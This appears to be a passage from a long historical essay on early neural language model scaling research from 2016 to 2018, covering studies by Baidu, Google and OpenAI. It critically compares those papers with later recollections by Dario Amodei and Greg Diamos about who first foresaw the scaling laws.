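Neither reply varied the amount of training text, and the models still had trouble with the rarer constructions. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 LSTMs with two layers of 100 to 1,600 units on 2 to 80 million words of Wikipedia. They tested the models on sentences written to isolate one grammatical construction at a time.

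Networks trained on 10 million words or more got over 99% of verbs right when the subject came directly before the verb. Accuracy improved as layers grew to 400 units, but not with 800 or 1,600. It also rose clearly when the training text grew from 2 to 10 million words and from 20 to 40 million, but did not rise from 40 to 80 million. Accuracy on some constructions barely changed. When a clause came between a noun and a later *himself* or *themselves*, it stayed between 61% and 76% across all network sizes and amounts of training text.

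The team then projected how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every further doubling of the text would cut the error by the same percentage as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words, which had brought the largest improvement after the first increase in text. On that assumption, an LSTM would need more than 10 billion words to match people on any of the eight constructions where the networks still trailed, and trillions of words to reach 99.99% accuracy on most constructions. They called this an impractically large amount.

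A constant percentage cut in error per doubling of the data is a power law, so, as with the Baidu curves, a small change in the rate greatly changes the amount of data projected. For agreement in long coordinated phrases, the drop in error from 20 to 40 million words implies a need for 10 billion words, the drop from 40 to 80 million implies 20 quadrillion, and the drop from 10 to 20 million implies a number with 79 digits. Only two of the eight constructions showed strong statistical evidence that the doubling behind the headline figures had improved accuracy at all, so the projection mostly extrapolates noise. Its lower end was also feasible, since Shazeer's team had already trained on 100 billion words in 2017.

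The measurements are much more reliable, but they cover a small range. The largest corpus was a tenth the size of the One Billion Word Benchmark, and the mixture-of-experts results had shown that larger networks gain less when there is little training text. Van Schijndel and colleagues also used the same dropout rate and starting learning rate for networks of all sizes, which may not have suited the largest ones.

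Their comparison with two early transformers is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's GPT, trained on a billion words, and Google's BERT, trained on 3.3 billion, did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten kinds of agreement. The scoring differed somewhat between the two types of model, and BERT couldn't use the words after the verb, as it normally does. Even so, training on at least ten times as much text had not consistently improved the results.

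### What news sentences could not teach

All of these tests used text that differed from the One Billion Word Benchmark, which consists almost entirely of sentences from news articles. A low loss on the benchmark shows that a model predicts news well, but not whether it can follow a story or a conversation. Training only on the benchmark gives a network very little of either to learn from.

Trinh and Le's experiments show how much the choice of training text mattered. They trained the same networks on five collections and compared their answers to the Winograd schemas. From worst to best, the collections were the One Billion Word Benchmark, Common Crawl (a huge scrape of the web), Wikipedia passages, books, and STORIES. The researchers built STORIES themselves from the web documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions, without using the answers. Most of these nearly one million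 documents were narratives. One network trained on them scored 62.6%, more than the average of ten networks trained on the other four collections.

This is good evidence that the training text mattered, but the comparison isn't clean, because networks for the other collections could start from weights already trained on the benchmark. It also doesn't show that breadth alone was enough. The broadest collection did poorly, and Trinh and Le found much of it unintelligible, while STORIES did best because it was similar to the test. They did credit variety when a mixed set of ten networks, trained on different collections, beat the same set trained on any single collection. But averaging works better when the networks make different mistakes, so part of that gain is little evidence of what any one network learned.

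Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, drew a stronger conclusion in a February 2026 interview (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*; also reported by Fortune, 2026). He recalled that the models before GPT-2 trained on narrow collections of about a billion words, and that doing better on one collection did not carry over well to other tasks. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction. In his account, the models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages gathered from across the web.

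GPT-1 and GPT-2 were both transformers, so architecture can't explain the difference. Size might explain it, because GPT-2 was more than ten times larger and trained on more text. Amodei's account therefore supports the idea that breadth of training text was a separate requirement, but it doesn't show how much breadth contributed. His account also fits the evidence from recurrent networks, where changing the text could matter more than averaging ten large models.

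### Which abilities followed loss

Among recurrent networks, the abilities that improved most reliably as loss fell were those needed constantly to predict ordinary text. Almost every sentence has a verb that must agree with its subject, and a translation model has to translate correctly to predict each word. Doing either badly raises the loss throughout training, so a network has to improve at them to lower its loss. Simple agreement was nearly perfect after 10 million words of training, while agreement past several attractors (intervening nouns that differ in number from the subject), which is much rarer, took a larger and better-tuned network.

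Perplexity is an average over all words, so a lower value did not guarantee progress on abilities that affect only a few of them, such as handling rare constructions or the common sense needed for the Winograd schema about a trophy. Some rare constructions did not improve with size in the recurrent networks of the time, and nobody had measured Winograd scores across a range of losses. Factual accuracy is the clearest example of an ability that low perplexity did not require, since the ensemble that generated text about a fictitious gathering at Hever Castle had record or near-record perplexity.

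Researchers could use the learning curves of 2017 to forecast a larger model's loss on similar text reasonably well, but not to forecast when that model could answer a Winograd schema, or whether a model trained on news ever would.

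## Who drew the conclusion at the time, and who remembers drawing it

Someone who read the three studies when they came out could have concluded that larger models were worth building for products such as speech recognisers and translators. A bolder reader could have added that developers can forecast how much a model will improve before they pay for it. The boldest conclusion was that scaling is a main route to general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. People who now recall predicting what happened tend to mean this last conclusion, but the work researchers published between 2016 and 2018 was mostly about better products and forecasts.

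### What the Google teams wanted

In their February 2016 paper, Jozefowicz and colleagues began discussing network size with "Unsurprisingly, size matters", so they evidently did not think they had discovered that larger networks do better. They argued that because language is complicated, a very good model of it would have to be large, and so would need a lot of text. They also considered language modelling crucial for getting computers to understand language, a bigger ambition than better translation. But they did not estimate how much the next increase in size would help, and they presented the twentyfold cut in total parameters as an achievement in itself. Longer word vectors also improved their results, but they called the extra parameters "less desirable".

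Near the end of the paper, the researchers hope that future work will focus on "reasonably sized datasets". They almost certainly mean datasets that are large enough, not moderately sized ones. In the same sentence they hold up ImageNet as the example to follow, and earlier in the paper they argue for moving beyond the small Penn Treebank because many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones.

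Shazeer's team was more ambitious. In January 2017 they opened *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* by calling scale "central to the success of deep learning". Their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, roughly seven times the parameters and ten times the text of their largest run.

Their reasons were practical. If a team adds GPUs in proportion to the number of experts, the parameters and network traffic per GPU stay the same, and so does the time per training step. A bigger cluster should therefore be enough to run such a model, but this argument includes no estimate of how low the model's perplexity would be. The team's largest model had just done slightly worse than a model half its size.

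Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, two of Google's most prominent AI researchers, were among the paper's seven authors, so they put their names to its trillion-parameter goal. This is weak evidence of what either believed about general intelligence. The paper's stated reason for wanting capacity was that a model needs it to absorb the knowledge in a large body of text. The paper was presented as a poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on the morning of 25 April 2017.

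### What the Baidu team wanted a forecast for

Hestness and colleagues began their December 2017 paper by saying it was "widely believed" that larger training sets and models improve accuracy and lead to better products. By their account, the weakest of the three conclusions was already common opinion. They wanted to measure the improvement, and the implications they discussed were for engineering: how to tell that a training run has gone wrong, when to collect more data, and which chips to build.

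They argued, for example, that each faster generation of chips would predictably improve accuracy. They also suggested that developers might accept shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic, which can reduce accuracy by up to 20%, because the time saved could go into training larger models on more data. They thought the lost accuracy might be "easily recoverable". Their own exponents make this believable for images but doubtful for language. If a shortcut raises the error by 20%, an image classifier needs about 1.8 times the data to compensate, while a word-level language model needs about 16 times.

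In Baidu's announcement, which ETF Trends republished, the team said it hoped to start a broader conversation about how to speed up deep learning. Hestness took the same message to industry. For a conference it ran with Intel, O'Reilly listed a 2018 talk in which Hestness would explain how to predict the accuracy and training time of models on larger datasets. This is only the second conclusion, a forecast that helps a company plan. In the paper, the team did not claim that the curves led to general intelligence.

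### How readers took it

Clark (2017) covered the study on 25 December in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, and called the finding useful but said it "still requires experimental validation". The study had already used 50 years of GPU time, so this criticism is strange unless Clark meant that somebody else should repeat the work. Clark also expected computing power to become as strategic as data for AI companies.

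In Clark's summary, researchers added computing power "&/or" data and got a predictable result. The Baidu curves don't support the "or", because the team had enlarged its networks along with the data.

In the same issue of the newsletter, Clark covered researchers at Uber who thought that evolutionary methods, which improve networks by trial and selection, might be the best way to exploit huge amounts of computing power. He also covered Salesforce software that designs network architectures automatically. Clark thought that such techniques were "likely to become very significant over the next two years", a stronger prediction than any in his item on Baidu. He had read the Baidu paper attentively, but he did not single out scaling up an existing design from the other ways to use more computing power.

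The technology writer Adrian Colyer was more enthusiastic, calling the work by Hestness and colleagues a wonderful study that "could even impact company strategies in some cases" in a March 2018 blog post. Colyer had found it through Nathan Benaich's quarterly summary of AI news, so at least two people were recommending it to a general technical audience. According to the post, a company could use the power law to estimate the return on collecting more data, and could look for a good model on a small dataset before scaling up, much as a start-up looks for a product that people want before it expands.

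Colyer first wrote that more data puts developers on "an exponential path of improvement". A reader objected that the relation was a slow power law, and Colyer agreed that the sentence made no sense. The correction matters when planning a budget, because under a power law each addition of data helps less than the last.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg were among those who read the same models sceptically. Based on their grammar tests in 2016, they disputed the idea that a better prediction score meant a better grasp of language. Their objection did not apply to the weaker claim that larger networks get better scores.

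### OpenAI's post on computing power

In May 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which comes closer to the boldest conclusion than any other document from these years. It reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and that in many fields more computation "seems to lead predictably to better performance". This is the forecasting conclusion, applied to computation instead of data and to many kinds of AI instead of four tasks. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that if the growth continued, developers and policymakers should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities", and that work on safety and misuse had to start at once.

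Amodei and Hernandez presented much more capable systems as a serious possibility, which is well short of saying that scaling leads to general intelligence. They listed new algorithms and data alongside computation as the drivers of progress, and warned that massive computation "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms". They were more confident that spending had plenty of room to grow, since the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

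Language models played little part in the post's argument. Its chart plots fifteen well-known results, including game-playing systems, image classifiers, Google's translation system and a Baidu speech recogniser, but not the large LSTMs of 2016 or the mixtures of experts. The chart measures computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Based on the training times and speeds in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, the best LSTM of 2016 used about 0.9 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI roughly estimates 79 for the translation system. The record language model had therefore used only about a hundredth of the computation that Google put into a translation product, and someone looking at the chart had no particular reason to expect the next big jump in language modelling.

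Researchers who worried about AI risk picked up the post quickly. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded the trend the next day, with a note that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. In *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from the following year, the writer recalled first taking the trend as evidence that "powerful AI is closer than we think". The writer was reacting to the growth in computing power shown in OpenAI's chart, not to the falling loss of language models.

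Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, probably did not co-write OpenAI's original post. AI Impacts, writing in 2018, named only Amodei and Hernandez. 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* also lists Sutskever, but it dates the post to 2019, and he was probably credited for a section on results from before 2012 that OpenAI added later. His co-authorship of the original would have been useful evidence because he often gets credit for an early belief in scaling, and the post would have been a dated statement from him.

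| Date | Who | Strongest conclusion in writing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues | Larger models are worth building |
| January 2017 | Shazeer's team | Larger models are worth building, up to a trillion parameters |
| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues | Improvement can be forecast |
| December 2017 | Clark | Improvement can be forecast, if others confirm the result |
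| March 2018 | Colyer | Improvement can be forecast well enough to guide spending |
| May 2018 | Amodei and Hernandez | Improvement can be forecast, and much more capable systems may follow |

### Where the Baidu study came from

Greg Diamos, who co-wrote the 2017 study, told the story behind it on *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast from Nutanix, which sells computing infrastructure. Around 2014 and 2015, Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory was building a speech recogniser for the company's search engine. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team, varied each of the system's settings in turn. One of the resulting plots seemed to show a simple relation between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the network.

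Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and decided this was the most interesting thing to work on. The group spent about a year trying to reproduce the relation on images, other speech models and language models, and "absolutely could not break it". It included language models because speech recognisers used them, in Diamos's words, "basically as a spell check".

A paper from the time, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), supports the main part of this. It described the speech recogniser two years before the larger study appeared, and its 34 authors, listed alphabetically, include Amodei, Diamos and Engel. The team trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of its recordings and reported that the share of wrong words fell as a power law, by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. They concluded that a speech system would keep improving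 with more labelled recordings. So for speech recognition, the conclusion that developers can forecast improvement was in print in December 2015, before any of the three language-model studies.

The figures themselves are less tidy than the summary.

| Hours of recordings | Wrong words, ordinary speech | Cut from ten times the data | Wrong words, noisy speech | Cut from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
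| 120 | 29.2% | | 51.0% | |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 53% | 23.0% | 55% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 39% | 13.6% | 41% |

On a true power law, both tenfold increases would cut the error by the same percentage. Here the 40% cut applies only to the second, and the curve keeps flattening within that range. Doubling the data from 1,200 hours cut the errors on ordinary speech by 16%, and doubling it from 6,000 hours cut them by 11%. The network's fixed size is a likely reason for the flattening. Diamos compared the relation to E = mc² and said it had one parameter. The 2017 formula has two, and getting lines as straight as the published ones took a year of resizing networks.

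Amodei and colleagues also varied the network's size. Widening the layers of one design increased it from 18 million to 100 million parameters and reduced its error rate on ordinary speech from 10.6% to 7.8%. They did not fit a curve to these results, but their experiments show both parts of the relation that Diamos describes.

Other details in the podcast are wrong or doubtful. Diamos thought the study of many applications came out in 2016, but it appeared in December 2017. Diamos also said that deep learning "didn't exist" when the speech project began, although *Deep Speech 2* traces neural networks in speech recognition back more than 20 years. These are ordinary slips in a spoken story and do not affect its outline.

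The claim that the team understood the implications from the start is harder to check. Diamos now calls the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", and says that Amodei in particular "really got it" and went on to put it into GPT-2. The 2017 paper contains no such sweeping claim. People in the laboratory may have talked this way and left it out of a technical paper, as researchers often do. But Amodei was at OpenAI by 2017 and is not an author of the larger study, so whatever Amodei understood at Baidu must have come mainly from the speech work, before the group tested whether the relation held in other areas.

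Diamos also says the relation has a theoretical explanation, but in 2017 Diamos and the other authors had none for their exponents. Perhaps Diamos meant an explanation of why the curves are power laws at all, which is an easier question than why the exponent is so much smaller for language than for images.

### What Amodei remembers

Amodei has told the story several times, and the parts about Baidu agree well with Diamos's account. In late 2024, he recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that he joined Baidu in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI and wondered what would happen if the speech networks were bigger, had more layers and were trained on more data. He said they got better, but "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", and described an informal sense that he shared with colleagues. The 2015 paper he co-wrote contains measurements, so he was either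 thinking of his first months or leaving the measuring to people like Engel. At that stage he thought the effect might be a quirk of speech recognition.

In this account, most experts thought AI lacked the right algorithms, and Amodei at first assumed they knew better. He attributes some of his foresight to "beginner's luck". The admission is useful because interviewers mostly talk to newcomers whose hunches turned out well.

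Amodei drew the conclusion about language later. He told Fridman that it "clicked" in 2017, when he saw the first results from GPT-1. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so the dates are compatible if he saw early results inside the company. In the 2026 interview with Patel, he also describes 2017 as the time when Alec Radford "was doing GPT-1".

The date of Amodei's memo is uncertain. He told Patel that he had held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", but added that "GPT-1 had just come out" when he wrote it. If he meant the public release, the memo dates from the middle of 2018 at the earliest, after his post with Hernandez. If he meant the first internal results, 2017 could be right. The order would help show whether his private theory led to the public post or grew out of it.

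As Amodei remembers it, the memo argued that clever techniques matter little and that only a few things count. He thinks there were seven:

1. the amount of computation
2. the quantity of data
3. its quality and breadth
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that can keep scaling
6. and 7. methods that keep the numbers inside the network stable

This is bolder than what he published at the time. In the 2018 post, he and Hernandez named new algorithms as one of the three drivers of progress, and called computation "often complementary" to them. The memo may have been bolder because people write more freely in private. But he was describing it from memory almost a decade later, and people tend to remember a view as stronger than it was once it has proved right.

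One item on the list has good support from the period. In 2015 the speech team suspected that variety in speakers, accents, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours recorded, which is recognisably the same idea as the memo's demand for broad data. They could not test this because their recordings lacked the necessary labels.

Amodei also says the memo was not specifically about language models. He meant the hypothesis to cover the work then under way on robotics, on reasoning as a separate problem, and on systems that learned games such as Go and Dota by playing them. If so, he did not draw it from the recurrent language models of 2016 and 2017. The turning points he names are speech at Baidu, GPT-1 and GPT-2.

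It is also unclear how sure he was. He told Fridman that he gained real conviction sometime between 2014 and 2017. But he told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he wasn't sure: "This was a 50/50 thing." He could have believed in the hypothesis and still given it even odds of leading to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. It is harder to explain how he could have first seen scaling in 2019 if he had noticed it in 2014. He probably meant GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He remembers giving it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of regression on numbers it had not been trained on. That was evidence about ability, which neither the speech results nor the Baidu curves for language could provide.

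The private conclusion was probably stronger than the public one, and it probably grew firmer over about five years. The interviews don't establish that anyone held it with much confidence by the end of 2017. By 2023 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast was introducing Amodei as "one of the very few people who has seen scaling coming for years". Both Amodei and Diamos have founded AI companies since 2017, and neither has much reason to play down how early they knew.

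Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever might have been the first to hold such views, and that the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the essayist Gwern Branwen reached them around the same time. Sutton's and Gwern's best-known statements came later, so they don't establish what either thought in 2017. Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, on the long-run advantage of methods that exploit computation, in 2019, and Gwern published an essay on the scaling hypothesis in 2020.

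### Who was first

Two claims about who first found the scaling relation are wrong if taken literally. Diamos presents it as a discovery made at Baidu, and Amodei told Fridman that OpenAI's paper of early 2020 was the one "where we first showed it for language".

Hestness and colleagues made a much more careful claim. They believed they were the first to measure learning curves and model sizes "for a broad range of application domains and models", and they listed earlier work on single applications. They thought the results of Banko and Brill's 2001 experiment on confusable words appeared to follow a power law. From those published results, they estimated that model size for two of the methods had to grow as the amount of text to the power 0.72, close to the 0.69 they found for two-layer LSTMs. They also cited the *Deep Speech 2* results and a 2017 study of image classification by Sun and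 colleagues.

The image study shows that people could see the benefit of more data without agreeing on the mathematical relationship. Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size", which Hestness and colleagues found curious. A logarithmic relationship and a power law can look alike over a short range but diverge over a longer one. If ten times the data cuts a classifier's error from 20% to 10%, the next tenfold increase would bring the error to zero under the logarithmic relationship, but only halve it to 5% under a power law. Since only one of the two could hold over a long range, it was worth testing many tasks to establish which one did.

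There is a strong case that the Baidu paper showed the power law for neural language models empirically before OpenAI did. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their study more than two years later and compared their results with Baidu's curves for words and characters. Amodei's statement is correct only if "it" means something broader, such as how to divide a fixed computing budget, which the Baidu team had not studied.

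The dispute therefore depends on what one means by a scaling law. The idea that error falls as a power law with data was decades old. Baidu deserves the credit for showing it in deep networks across four fields, and OpenAI for turning it into a rule for allocating computation, though its first version was wrong.

OpenAI may have got the idea from Baidu. Amodei is an obvious link, and he and Diamos both say that the speech work mattered. The idea may also have come through Sutskever, whom Jozefowicz and colleagues thanked in 2016 for help and discussions on the large LSTMs. At least one of OpenAI's founders therefore knew that work closely, though the acknowledgement doesn't show what he concluded from it at the time.
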